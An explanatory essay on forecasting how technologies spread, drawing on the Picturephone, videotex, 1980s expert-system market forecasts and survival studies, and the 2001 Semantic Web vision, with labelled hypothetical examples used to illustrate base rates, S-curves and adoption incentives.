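# What failed and partial technology visions reveal about forecasting AI capability diffusion

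## What it means to forecast how a technology spreads

A forecast of technology diffusion is an estimate of how many people or organisations will use a technology, and by when. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time, and adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology regularly. Both differ from capability, which is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it. Public accounts of new technologies often confuse capability with use, describing what a machine will do and assuming that people will want it.

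Computing has produced many such accounts, or technology visions, that are detailed enough to compare with later events. In the 1980s, there was one for expert systems, programs that apply human experts' rules to reach a recommendation. In 2001, there was one for the Semantic Web, a plan to add machine-readable meaning to web pages. People now make similar forecasts about AI agents, which use a language model and software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

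An older case shows how far a technology's use can fall short of its capability. In 1969 AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, was about to sell the Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a small screen. Julius Molnar, executive vice president of its research arm, predicted in the Bell Laboratories Record's *The Picture of the Future* that before the turn of the century the Picturephone would "displace today's means of communication" and make many trips unnecessary. The device worked. Engineers had put 41 sets into Westinghouse offices in Pittsburgh and New York, any set could dial any other, and the journal described the users as enthusiastic. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, company officials expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s.

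Commercial Picturephone service opened in Pittsburgh in 1970 with 38 sets at eight companies. By 1974 five remained, according to Historic Pittsburgh's *Mayor Flaherty and the Picturephone* (1970), the catalogue entry for a photograph of the first call. Chicago did better, peaking at 453 sets in early 1973, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II*. AT&T gave up on selling the service nationwide that year.

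### Four objects of a forecast

A forecast about a technology may concern its capability, the first product people can buy, the share of a population that adopts it, or its economic effect. For example, suppose a company announces a robot that folds laundry, and a forecaster makes four predictions that year.

| Object of the forecast | Prediction | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | By year 5 a machine folds a mixed load as well as a person | A laboratory machine does so in year 4 | Right |
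| First product | Households can buy one by year 7 | It goes on sale in year 9 | Two years late |
| Share of adopters | 30% of households own one in year 15 | 3% do | Wrong by a factor of ten |
| Economic effect | Sales reach $2 billion a year by year 15 | They do, because hotels and hospitals buy the folding arm alone | Right, for the wrong reason |

The company can truthfully advertise that its forecaster foresaw the machine and the revenue, and a critic who agrees on all the facts can point to the 97% of homes without one. The last row also shows that a forecast can miss one of the four objects and still get later ones right.

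Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make similar distinctions for AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "invention" for new methods that improve what AI can do, "innovation" for products and applications, "adoption" for a user's decision, and "diffusion" for the wider social process through which adoption rises. In a legal example from Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool in large numbers. Narayanan's slide presentation of the same title matches each stage with a measure. It pairs methods with benchmarks (standard tests), products with uplift studies (tests of how much a tool helps people at their work), early adoption with surveys, and later adaptation with economic indicators.

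Forecasts can go wrong when they use the measure for one stage as evidence about another. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this reveals little about its ability to practise law, since a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. The Westinghouse trial left room for the same mistake at the next stage. Enthusiasm among the users of its 41 trial sets is decent evidence that the product was pleasant to use, but poor evidence about how many firms would pay $160 a month for it.

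A large share of people can also use a technology without much economic effect. A study cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those numbers are old, but a headcount still gives someone who tries a tool once a month the same weight as someone who works in it all day. The economic effect can also take a long time to appear. The essay draws on the economic historian Paul David's analysis of electrification, in which the productivity gains took nearly forty years to show after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines.

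AT&T predicted both share and economic effect when it suggested that the Picturephone might be a billion-dollar business by 1980, with perhaps a million sets in use. Taken literally, that is $1,000 per set per year. The tariff of $160 a month came to $1,920 a year before charges for extra minutes, so the forecast seems to include a third, unstated prediction that the price would fall by about half.

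### The S-curve

When a technology catches on, the share of people using it usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. The curve is almost flat at first, then climbs steeply, and flattens again near a ceiling because most of the people who will ever adopt the technology have done so.

How fast adoption seems to be moving depends on whether one measures percentage growth or percentage points gained. NTIA's *Falling Through the Net* (2000), a US Commerce Department study of home computing, reports that internet access among households with incomes below $15,000 rose from 7.1% to 12.7% between December 1998 and August 2000. Among households with incomes of $75,000 or more, it rose from 60.3% to 77.7%. Access grew faster in percentage terms among the poorer households (79% against 29%), but the richer households gained about three times as many percentage points. Percentage growth is highest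 near the bottom of an adoption curve, where the base is small, while gains in points are largest in the middle.

This makes it easy to read too much into early data. A product can go from 1% to 2% of homes whether its ceiling is 5% or 95%. Forecasters usually want to know the ceiling most, but the first few years of data contain very little information about it. Not every product follows an S-curve, either, as when the number of Picturephone sets in Pittsburgh fell from 38 to five.

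### Reference classes, base rates and survivorship bias

Predicting whether a technology will catch on is different from predicting how fast it will spread. One way to predict whether it will catch on is to look at what happened in similar past cases. These cases are called the reference class, and the share of them in which a defined outcome occurred is the base rate.

Suppose that in one decade forty companies each predicted that a quarter of homes would use their new device within fifteen years, and that eight were right. The base rate of success is 8 out of 40, or 20%. Much later, a historian reconstructs the list from museum catalogues and company histories, and finds all eight successes but only eight of the thirty-two failures. The historian therefore reports a base rate of 8 out of 16, or 50%. This error is survivorship bias, which comes from drawing conclusions only from cases that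 lasted or that people remembered. Anyone who learns about forecasting from famous failures has the opposite problem, because a collection of them makes success look rarer than it was.

Even with a complete list, the forecaster has to choose which class of devices to use, and no rule determines how narrow it should be. Suppose ten of the forty devices already had paying customers when the prediction came out, and six of those ten succeeded. The base rate is then 60% for devices with customers and about 7% (2 out of 30) for the rest. The narrower class is a closer match for a new device with customers, but it has so few cases that one different result would change the rate by ten percentage points.

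AT&T's managers used Bell Labs' earlier inventions, at least implicitly, as a reference class for the Picturephone, and this misled them. According to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*, Bell Labs' technological achievements had always become successful commercial products until then, so the company was surprised when the Picturephone, which had cost $500 million to develop, failed. A base rate of 100% from one's own laboratory ought to raise suspicion. A better reference class might have been devices that are useless until other people buy them too.

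A sceptic could be just as wrong by extrapolating from past failures. Public Picturephone booths in 1964, the office sets of 1970, a colour VideoPhone in 1992 and a wireless version in 2000 were all commercial disappointments, and Invention & Technology judged that video calling remained "a niche product at best". In 2025, however, Statistics Austria's *ICT usage in households* survey of people aged 16 to 74 put the use of video calls at 74%, up from 69% a year earlier.

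### Four ways of missing

That reversal is why "right" and "wrong" are too coarse for judging a vision. Some visions come true roughly as described and on time, but distinguishing among the others takes four labels.

A vision has failed if neither the function nor the predicted use arrived. It is partial if components spread but the whole did not, as with the laundry robot whose folding arm ended up in hotels. It is late if the technology the forecaster had in mind reached the predicted use well after the forecast date, for instance if 30% of homes owned the robot in year 30. It is reached by another route if the function arrived through different technology, as would happen if most households switched to fabrics that need no folding and got the neat cupboards the company promised without buying its robot.

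Video calling belongs under the last label rather than "late" because it not only arrived after Molnar's deadline but also runs on devices other than the Picturephone. The Early Television Museum attributes its eventual success to faster, smaller equipment and to the move of video into the computer. Even so, Molnar's strongest claim was that seeing would displace other ways of communicating, and in the Austrian survey more people used email (86%) than video calls. All these labels depend on when they are applied, and "failed" would have been a fair verdict on video calling in 1973 or in 2000.

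Home information services are a cleaner example. In 1982 the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation, published a study of teletext and videotex, systems that sent text and simple graphics to a television or a cheap terminal. Only videotex let the user reply. *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* (Walton, 1982) reported the researchers' best estimate that close to 40% of American households could use teletext by the early 1990s, depending above all on whether advertisers took part. The study expected fairly widespread use of such services in 1998 for messages, shopping, information and banking.

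Pew Research Center revisited the study three decades later and found that much of this described the internet fairly well, though some predictions, such as routine electronic referenda, were wrong. Teletext and videotex themselves never spread as the study assumed, which Pew attributes mainly to slow speeds and the lack of common standards. According to NTIA, 26.2% of American households had internet access by December 1998.

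The 1982 study's usefulness depended on the reader. Its forecast that home banking would make branches matter less would have helped a bank decide how many to build, but a publisher about to invest in videotex would have done badly to rely on the study. Newspaper and media companies lost at least $100 million on videotex before closing their services by the mid-1980s, according to the American Journalism Review.

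The label also changes a forecaster's base rate. If three of ten visions arrive as described, three arrive by another route and four never arrive, the success rate is 30% for the technologies the visions named and 60% for the functions they promised. The higher rate applies to whether software will handle most business travel bookings in ten years, but the lower rate applies to whether today's design of AI agent will be the software that does it, and to investments in a particular product. Counting videotex only as a failure would understate public demand for online services.

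Whether videotex succeeded depends on the country as well as the year. France's Teletel network was a great success, and Feenberg points out in *From Information to Communication* that it used only technology that was readily available in the countries where videotex had failed. He attributes the difference to social inventions in the French system.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

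Case histories offer possible explanations for why a technology spreads or fails. Noll (1992), in *Anatomy of a failure*, attributed the Picturephone's failure to perceived usefulness rather than technology, because people responded well to the innovation but did not want to use it themselves. Steve Schnaars and Cliff Wymbs, in a 2004 paper summarised in *Our love affair with the videophone*, also pointed to cost, a depressed economy and the lack of a critical mass, since no one wanted a set when no one else had one. The Picturephone's failure is consistent with all of these explanations. The later spread of video calling helps a little to narrow them down, because it makes a permanent dislike of being seen an unlikely cause and makes cost and critical mass more plausible. But no single history can establish how often a lack of critical mass causes a product to fail.

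Frequencies must come from scored forecasts. A researcher collects many dated predictions, checks each against the outcome and computes an error rate, ideally for each horizon (the number of years between making a forecast and the date it is about). This works only for definite predictions. "A million by 1980" is easy to score, but "displace today's means of communication" requires considerable judgment, so two careful scorers could compute different error rates from the same list.

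Adoption data, such as repeated household surveys, show how quickly a technology spread, for example how many years it took to go from a tenth of homes to half of them. They are the best guide to how steep the middle of an S-curve can be, but they don't reliably show how likely a technology is to get that far. Statistical agencies seldom start counting a product before it has a sizeable number of users, so one that peaks at 453 sets in Chicago is unlikely to appear in the data.

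## Expert systems: sales forecasts, deployments and what survived

Market researchers and the trade press began counting expert systems when only a few hundred existed, so the early record is fuller than for most technologies. Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems Wall* (1985), the text of an exhibit, reports that industry was using several hundred in the mid-1980s, in jobs ranging from canning soup to planning space missions. By January 1990, several hundred medium-sized and large systems and several thousand smaller ones were in use, according to Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990), the annual review in a newsletter that the consultant Paul Harmon edited. Yet many of the companies selling the software were losing money, and sales were far below forecasts.

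### How an expert system reaches a recommendation

An expert system consists mainly of a knowledge base, which holds facts and if-then rules, and an inference engine, a general-purpose program that decides which rules to apply and in what order. The sequence of steps depends on the case, whereas in an ordinary program the programmer fixes it in advance.

Many of the rules are heuristics, the rules of thumb that experienced people use. *Expert Systems*, a Canadian government study (Letendre, 1985), gave the example of taking the centre square first in tic-tac-toe. Good heuristics save a lot of searching. Letendre reported that the chess ending of king and knight against king and rook has two million possible positions but can be solved with 30 rules.

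The February 1990 issue of Harmon's newsletter reproduced the second rule below, which was written in a commercial tool called ADS and is for raising a customer's credit limit. The first and third rules are additions that complete the example.

1. If the customer took less than 30 days to pay, on average, over the past year, then the payment history is "under 30 days".
2. If the old credit limit is above $10,000 and the payment history is "under 30 days", then the new credit limit is the old limit plus $5,000.
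3. If the order is no larger than the new credit limit, then approve the order.

Suppose a customer with a $12,000 limit orders goods worth $16,000, and a clerk asks the system whether to accept. The engine works backwards from the question, a method called backward chaining. Only rule 3 can recommend approval, and it needs the new credit limit. Rule 2 can supply that from the old limit, which is in the company's database, and the payment history. Rule 1 can supply the payment history if the clerk types in how long the customer usually takes to pay. The clerk enters 24 days, so the payment history is "under 30 days", the new limit is $17,000, and the system recommends approval. If the clerk asks why, the system can list the three rules it used.

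If the customer takes 31 days to pay instead of 24, Rule 1 doesn't apply. No other rule supplies a payment history, so the system can't make a recommendation. A credit manager would hardly notice the difference, but the program can't handle it until someone writes another rule.

### Why the rules were expensive

To build an expert system, a knowledge engineer interviewed an expert and translated the answers into if-then rules. INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), a market forecast, warned that projects could stall for lack of knowledge engineers. The software cost up to $80,000, and a workstation that served one user cost another $30,000. In 1987, Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, asked the president of Fujitsu Laboratories what message to take back to the United States. The president replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."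 Feigenbaum told the story at a reunion of the industry's founders, which the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) records.

People then had to update the rules as circumstances changed. If the company in the example decides to raise limits by $6,000 instead of $5,000, someone edits one line. But if it decides to treat export customers differently, all three rules may need new conditions, and whoever adds them must check that the old versions don't still apply to exports. This gets much harder with a thousand rules. MYCIN, a medical diagnosis program from Stanford University, worked well when its rules were complete and correct. But according to *Advanced Information Systems*, the rules were hard to set up, and the faulty ones were hard to find when a doctor disagreed with the result. MYCIN's developers added a second expert system, TEIRESIAS, to help people correct MYCIN.

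Engineers at Nokia had similar trouble. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, looked back at eight systems they had helped build from 1986 onwards. One was meant to capture the design rules of experienced radio engineers. Its prototype was fairly easy to build, but the system was hard to update. Another, MATIAS, assessed applications for farm loans at a Finnish bank. Most of its knowledge was already in written policies and regulations, so the developers had little need to extract it from experts. The system still took a few thousand rules, which they found difficult to check and maintain.

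In *Expert Systems* (1986), Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik thought that programming directly in Lisp, a language popular in AI research, suited applications that needed only a small amount of knowledge that seldom changed. Much of the expertise that companies pay for is extensive or changes often. Harmon estimated at the 2018 reunion that even a state-of-the-art knowledge base would be out of date within a year or two without maintenance.

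### What the early successes saved

The most celebrated system was XCON, used by the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC assembled each minicomputer to the customer's specification, and about 20% of its systems had a problem. From 1980 XCON checked orders for missing or incompatible parts and printed instructions for the factory. Letendre reported a success rate of 99% and savings of $20 million a year.

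The $20 million was an estimate that circulated among AI specialists, and Letendre warned that outsiders could not be certain of it. He was confident only that XCON made a profit, because DEC had since developed a companion system for its sales staff. The companion system is decent evidence that DEC was satisfied with XCON, but weak evidence for the $20 million figure. DEC also had a training programme for knowledge engineers and a skilled maintenance group to support the two systems, and it is unclear whether the estimate allows for their cost. INPUT, which referred to "DEC's hyped-up XCON", thought that maintenance might make some expert systems uneconomical.

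Other famous dollar figures are weaker evidence of what expert systems achieved. PROSPECTOR, a geological program, showed the extent of a molybdenum deposit worth more than $100 million, but geologists already knew the deposit existed. A system for power stations correctly diagnosed the fault behind a $1.2 million shutdown, but only in a test held after the shutdown. Letendre took both cases from a book by Pamela McCorduck and Feigenbaum, who had founded a company that sold expert systems.

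A program that indexed news stories for Reuters has a better record. It took minutes to index a story, where people had taken one to two days. The newsletter reported in October 1990 that the system should cut costs by $752,000 that year. A later US Commerce Department study, *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, put the savings from what appears to be the same system at more than $1.25 million in a then-recent year. An expert system could clearly be worth having for its user, but these savings are little evidence of how many other companies had a suitable problem or what they would pay a supplier to solve it.

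### Sales forecasts and outcomes

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, wrote that Wall Street had become disillusioned after "a predicted $4 billion market" proved an order of magnitude smaller. The figure probably came from the magazine Electronics Week, which in November 1984 predicted a world market of $4,023 million in 1990. That forecast, which Letendre reprinted, covered all of artificial intelligence, including computer vision, natural-language software and special hardware. Expert systems accounted for $1,243 million of it. If this is the right source, and Gill meant expert-system sales, part of the tenfold miss comes from comparing those sales with a forecast for the whole field.

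Some forecasts were higher still. Laws (1983), in *IRD Report*, circulated a prediction by the research firm International Resource Development that AI revenue would grow from $70 million to $8 billion in ten years. Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm, expected a world market of $11 billion by 1990. INPUT was more cautious. It expected spending on expert-system applications to reach $455 million in 1990, and spending on tools and languages for building them to reach $230 million. (INPUT also printed $445 million for the applications, but only $455 million fits its total.)

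The Commerce Department estimated the world AI market for 1993 at $900 million, with about two-thirds of it in North America. It estimated expert systems in North America at $350 million, but $171 million of that was the value of systems companies had developed for themselves, which leaves about $180 million in purchases.

| Forecaster | Market | Predicted | Estimate for 1993 | Predicted ÷ estimate |
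|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur D. Little | All AI | $11,000 million in 1990 | $900 million | 12.2 |
| International Resource Development | All AI | $8,000 million in 1993 | $900 million | 8.9 |
| Electronics Week | All AI | $4,023 million in 1990 | $900 million | 4.5 |
| INPUT | Expert systems, purchases | $685 million in 1990 | about $180 million | 3.8 |
| Electronics Week | Expert systems | $1,243 million in 1990 | about $525 million | 2.4 |

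The last row assumes that North America had the same share of expert systems as of AI in general, and it counts in-house development, which makes the forecast look more accurate. The INPUT row depends on definitions of software and services that may not match exactly. All the forecasts for 1990 are compared with sales in 1993. Suppliers' revenue more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, so the forecasts would probably look worse against actual 1990 sales. Even with these advantages, every forecast was too high by a factor of at least two.

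A second INPUT forecast must also have been wrong. *Artificial Intelligence* (1986) predicted that sales of AI software and services in France, Italy, Britain and West Germany would rise from nearly $80 million to more than $800 million by 1991. In 1993, the whole world outside North America accounted for only about $300 million. INPUT had interviewed 127 computer users and found that many saw no worthwhile application for AI or felt they knew too little to judge. It treated this largely as a marketing problem. It also pointed to the governments and large companies investing in AI, and reasoned that either AI had a serious commercial future or all of them were wasting their money.

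Forecasters agreed fairly closely on the size of the market in 1985 but were wrong about its growth. The trade publication AI Trends put American sales of expert systems at $73.7 million for that year, and INPUT's figures add up to $75 million. According to AI Trends, sales had roughly doubled every year, from $9.3 million in 1982 to $17.3 million in 1983 and $38.2 million in 1984. The Electronics Week forecast amounts to growth of 86% a year for seven years, which is close to that earlier rate, but early growth is a poor guide to how large a market will eventually become.

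The early customers were also unusual. Brad Allen, who worked at the software company Inference, recalled at the 2018 reunion that its revenue reached a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped its product. He called this an illusion, because the buyers were early adopters and government money had distorted everyone's idea of the market. After trying the technology, many of these buyers found it too expensive or decided to do the work themselves.

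Fear of Japanese competition encouraged the spending. In 1982 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a joint programme with industry to develop computers for logical inference and make Japan dominant in AI applications. INPUT put the project first among the forces behind market growth, since American manufacturers had already lost ground to Japan in televisions and cars, and Letendre reported that other governments had set up costly programmes in response. The project's engineers built prototype parallel computers and software for them before it ended in 1992, but no large commercial market for such machines followed. By 1993, according to the Commerce Department study, Japan did lead the world in one branch of AI, fuzzy logic, an American invention that Japanese manufacturers had put into camcorders and washing machines.

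Some advice to buy expert systems came just as their suppliers were getting into trouble. In October 1987 Butler Cox (1987), a British consultancy, told senior managers that the systems were an opportunity "for business now" and advised them how to act on it. *Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988) described 1987–88 as a "terrible period" in which the four leading new American software companies all lost money and cut staff. Butler Cox may still have given its clients good advice, since a supplier can lose money on a product that its customers find useful.

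Customers also made forecasts. In Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, the head of AI at Du Pont said the chemical company had 200 expert systems in use and expected to have 2,000 by 1990. Such a target depends heavily on what counts as a system. Nurminen and colleagues summarise a later study of 130 expert systems at Du Pont, which found that most were very small and built by a single developer. A company could have 2,000 systems like these and spend less on them than DEC spent on XCON.

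### A forecaster who checked the results

Harmon published projections for the coming year and revisited them twelve months later, which few of these forecasters did. He warned readers that his method was "less than scientific", since it relied on suppliers' statements and discreet telephone calls. Cutter Information Corp. published the following figures for American unit sales of tools for building expert systems. The ratios and growth rates are calculated from them.

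| Type of tool | 1988 sales | Projected for 1989 | Sold in 1989 | Sold ÷ projected | Projected growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized (PCs and workstations) | 3,500, first put at 4,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 | 64% | 56% | 29% |
| Mainframe | 175 | 400 | 237 | 59% | 129% | 35% |
| Lisp-based | 900 | 1,100 | 970 | 88% | 22% | 8% |

Sales of small PC tools also fell well short of the projected 70,000. Sales of tools for specific problems exceeded the projected 200, though Harmon had little confidence in his revenue figures for them.

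More than half of the error in Harmon's 1989 forecast for mid-sized tools came from overestimating 1988 sales. He had believed that suppliers sold 4,500 in 1988, but that number included some European sales, and he later reduced it to 3,500. If he had applied the same growth rate to the corrected number, he would have forecast about 5,400 instead of 7,000.

The Lisp projection's 88% accuracy comes mostly from the previous year's sales, as it does for any one-year forecast. Harmon expected sales to rise by 200, and they rose by 70. Even that increase is inflated, because he had moved two products, GoldWorks and G2, into the Lisp category in the meantime. Under the original definition, sales may have fallen.

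Revenue is harder to check. In the text, suppliers of mid-sized tools earned $23.5 million in 1988 and about $30 million in 1989, but the table lists those amounts one year later. The table's projected total for 1990 is also $10 million less than the sum of its components. Depending on which mid-sized figure is right, tool suppliers earned between $105 million and $113 million in 1989, including consulting. The research firm Ovum had just published estimates about twice as high as Harmon's, and he attributed the difference to Ovum ignoring discounts and site licences. Estimates for the current year differed too much for anyone to score a forecast for the next year very precisely.

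Harmon had also made eleven predictions in words, and he scored 8 as right, 1 as mostly right and 2 as wrong. These did much better than his numerical forecasts, in large part because they were loosely worded. He had predicted that Lisp machine vendors and general-purpose Lisp tools would "all but disappear" in 1989, and he marked this right even though he had just estimated that suppliers had sold 979 such tools. He also marked right his prediction that the overall market would grow slowly, although he had projected that mainframe sales would more than double. He admitted that the predictions had been "pretty general and rather conservative" and promised to be more specific about 1990.

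Harmon's main prediction was that 1990 would be a good year for users and well-placed suppliers, and that better years would follow. "In other words, the AI winter is over," he wrote, using the industry's name for a collapse of interest and funding. He was right about 1990, which was the only profitable year between 1989 and 1992 for the AI companies in the Commerce Department's survey. But over those four years the companies lost about $11 million on revenue of $224 million, largely because the mainframe business, which Harmon had picked as the winner, collapsed. Four publicly traded suppliers outside the survey lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million between 1988 and 1993.

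One of his less important predictions, that the term "expert systems" would go out of use, proved very accurate. He joked that he might have to rename the newsletter, Expert Systems Strategies, and by September it had become Intelligent Software Strategies.

### How many systems lasted

Suppliers' accounts can't show whether the systems already installed were any good, so Gill used a telephone survey to trace an important subset of the commercial expert systems in a 1987 catalogue. He collected detailed information on what had happened to each by 1992. About a third were still thriving, but most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. If the rate of loss was constant, about a fifth of the surviving systems disappeared each year.

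Gill found that the systems' short lives were mainly due to users who did not accept them, developers who left, difficult handovers from development to maintenance, and changes in the organisation's priorities. Technical or economic failure did not explain most cases. He classed the main causes as managerial problems, which is fair but may understate the technology's role. If a program becomes useless when one person resigns, the manager should have kept that person, but it is also a weakness of the program that nobody else can maintain it. Handovers are partly a technical problem too, because they are harder when the product is a large set of interacting rules that need constant revision.

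A company may also stop using an expert system for reasons other than failure. DXCON, one of the Nokia systems, configured several hundred deliveries of telephone exchanges before the company stopped using it around 1997, because the fixed-exchange business had become less important. It would count as abandoned in a survey like Gill's, but it had probably done what Nokia wanted.

Survival can be just as misleading, because a system can stay in use without doing what it was built to do. Of Nokia's eight systems, three had clearly gone out of use by 2002, three clearly survived in some form, and the status of the other two was uncertain. But one of the survivors, the radio-design system, remained only as a graphical interface to another company's simulator, without the rules that were supposed to replace an experienced engineer. Similarly, the developers of Nokia's project planner, one of the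 uncertain cases, had set out to automate scheduling, but users mostly preferred to move the tasks around by hand.

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* is much more positive. It found records of 440 expert systems in use in the literature of those years and concluded that they had become indispensable for effective management. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because Gill followed systems over time, whereas the literature survey counted any system with a published description of it in operation.

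People usually publish such descriptions when a system is new and working. Nurminen and colleagues observe that the literature mostly covers prototypes and systems used only briefly, so it misses problems that take years to appear. Developers have little reason to write a second article when the company switches the system off. A count of publications therefore keeps growing even if the number of working systems is falling. In the survey, 97% of the papers dated from 1986 or later, so many of the systems had not had time to fail.

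Secrecy probably kept some successes out of the literature, since a company with a valuable system might well keep quiet about it. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in *Expert systems in UK business*, gave up on a statistical analysis because most of the projects they wanted to study were confidential. Still, the missing successes seem unlikely to outnumber the missing failures. *Contrasting successful and unsuccessful Expert Systems* (1992) notes that many systems never reached full implementation, and few of those would have had an article to themselves.

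According to Nurminen and colleagues, the systems Gill followed had initially been reported as successes. His one-third figure is therefore an estimate of the share of apparently successful systems that lasted five years. The share for all expert-system projects was presumably lower.

### Rule engines after the expert-system boom

Large companies used AI much more widely than the suppliers' results would suggest. The Commerce Department study estimated that 70% to 80% of the Fortune 500 were using AI to some degree in 1993, a year when only one AI supplier had sales above $40 million. Many companies had tried the technology, or used it for a few narrow tasks, without spending much on it. The study also noted that AI was increasingly part of other software, where buyers no longer saw it as a separate product and AI sales figures would tend to miss it.

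In January 1990 Harmon recommended Ask Dan, an expert system for preparing tax returns, by then sold as Tax Cut. He liked that it did the job better than its competitors without emphasizing that it was an expert system. Harmon's *Where In the World Are Rules-Based Expert Systems* (2017) says that by the end of the 1980s most researchers had turned from rules to methods that seemed better at learning.

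Business-rule software, which applies a company's own policies and procedures to individual cases, was the most direct successor to the inference engine. Harmon said at the Computer History Museum reunion that most of its suppliers were old expert-system companies, or firms that had bought them, and that they had spent much of the 1990s looking for something else to sell. Their customers were mainly banks and government agencies. One bank, Wells Fargo, had about 300 people working on rules when Harmon last heard. Business rules were the subject of large conferences around 2008 to 2010. Companies that sold software for managing business processes then bought several of the suppliers.

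Business rules avoid the problem that the president of Fujitsu Laboratories complained about, because a bank has already written down its lending policy and nobody needs to interview an expert for months to discover it. The rules still need maintenance, as the developers of MATIAS found with farm loans, but a bank has to keep its policies up to date anyway.

Expert systems were a partial success. Rule engines spread, but companies did not come to run several programs each containing the judgment of their best people, as the larger vision had predicted. Harmon gave much the same assessment in 2018 and said he still saw no demand for such programs. Several other pioneers at the same meeting disagreed about the demand and blamed tools that were too hard to use and chief executives who had chosen the wrong markets.

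## The Semantic Web: the 2001 vision and the web of 2026

An expert system reasons with facts and rules that one organisation has collected. The Semantic Web was a plan to let software do the same with facts and rules from anywhere on the web. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, explained the plan with Hendler and Lassila in *The Semantic Web*, published in the magazine Scientific American in May 2001. The article inspired a research community that still exists.

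The 2001 article "The Semantic Web" begins with a story about a brother and sister, Pete and Lucy, whose mother needs regular physical therapy. At the doctor's office, Lucy instructs her software agent through a handheld browser. The agent gets details of the treatment from the doctor's agent, then looks for clinics that are covered by her mother's insurance, within 20 miles of her mother's home, and rated excellent or very good. It compares the clinics' free appointments with Pete's and Lucy's calendars and produces a plan within a few minutes.

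Pete doesn't like the plan, because the hospital is across town and he would be driving back in rush hour. His own agent searches again with stricter preferences, using data that Lucy's agent has already sorted, and finds a closer clinic with earlier times. Pete has to move some less important appointments. The insurer also doesn't list the clinic under physical therapists, but the agent has confirmed by other means that the insurance covers it. That night Pete has the agent explain how it found the clinic. *Software Agents (image)* reproduces the labels from the article's illustration, in which Lucy's agent also agrees a fee with a clinic-finding service and makes a tentative reservation.

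### How software would combine facts from different websites

The basic unit of the Semantic Web is a triple, a statement with a subject, a verb and an object. The Resource Description Framework (RDF) is the standard for writing triples. An ontology is a file that defines terms and the relations between them, usually with rules for drawing conclusions. In this invented example, three organisations publish triples on their own websites:

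- Elm Clinic: (Elm Clinic) (offers) (physiotherapy); (Elm Clinic) (is in) (Ithaca).
- An insurer: (Basic Plan) (pays for) (physical therapy); (Basic Plan) (is valid in) (New York State).
- A health association, in an ontology: (physiotherapy) (means the same as) (physical therapy); (Ithaca) (is part of) (New York State).

The ontology also contains two rules:

1. If a clinic is in a city, and the city is part of a state, then the clinic is in that state.
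2. If a clinic offers a treatment, and a plan that is valid in the clinic's state pays for that treatment, then the plan covers the treatment at that clinic.

Suppose Lucy's agent needs to know whether the Basic Plan covers physical therapy at Elm Clinic. The agent uses Rule 1 to infer that the clinic is in New York State. The ontology's first triple lets it treat the clinic's "physiotherapy" as the insurer's "physical therapy". It then uses Rule 2 to conclude that the plan covers the treatment, which is not stated on any of the three websites. The agent can save these steps as a proof for another program to check.

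Real RDF uses a web-style identifier in place of each of these words, so that two publishers can't accidentally use one word for different things. Berners-Lee and colleagues imagined a business that sends clowns to its customers' birthdays, using a database in which "address" means the billing address. Many of the clowns end up at post offices. Identifiers don't help if the facts are wrong, however. If Elm Clinic offers only massage but lists it as physiotherapy, the agent reaches a false conclusion even though its reasoning is valid.

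The plan relied on publishers to mark up the meaning of their pages because software in 2001 couldn't reliably extract it from ordinary text. With markup, an agent could determine which days Dr Hartman works at a clinic "without needing artificial intelligence on the scale of" the film computer Hal or the Star Wars robot C-3PO. The clinic's office manager would add the markup with off-the-shelf software.

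### Why publishers and developers waited for each other

A clinic that adds markup pays for it now, but benefits only if someone builds an agent that uses it. Suppose a region has 1,000 clinics, and markup costs each of them $400 a year. Running a booking agent costs a developer $300,000 a year. For each clinic with markup, the agent brings in $1,000 a year in extra profit for the clinic and $600 a year in patient fees for the developer.

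If all the clinics take part, each gains $600 a year and the developer gains $300,000. But a clinic that goes first loses $400, since there is no agent to send it patients, and a developer who goes first loses $300,000. Even if 50 enthusiastic clinics add markup, the developer collects only $30,000 in fees. The developer needs 500 clinics to break even, and no clinic has a reason to go first.

Hogan's review *The Semantic Web: Two Decades On* describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. To solve it, enthusiasts persuaded many organisations to publish Linked Data, meaning RDF data with links to other people's data, on the implicit promise that applications would follow. The applications mostly failed to appear, and by 2013 about 29% of 427 public query services had gone offline. It was also unclear how a publisher that relies on advertising would earn money from visits by software.

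### Search results as a reward for publishers

In 2011 the major search engines launched schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing things such as products and events. A website that used it could get a "rich snippet", a search result with extras such as an image or a star rating, which attracts more clicks. The benefit went to the individual publisher and came from search, which already had an enormous audience.

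In the clinic example, suppose the extra clicks are worth $500 a year. Markup now earns a clinic $100 a year after costs, even if no other clinic has it and nobody has built an agent. 500 clinics might add markup for that reason and still leave the developer without a business, because the agent can't book anything unless clinics also publish their available appointments. Publishing those would cost each clinic another $300 a year, so if the search engine displays only ratings and opening hours, clinics will mark up only those.

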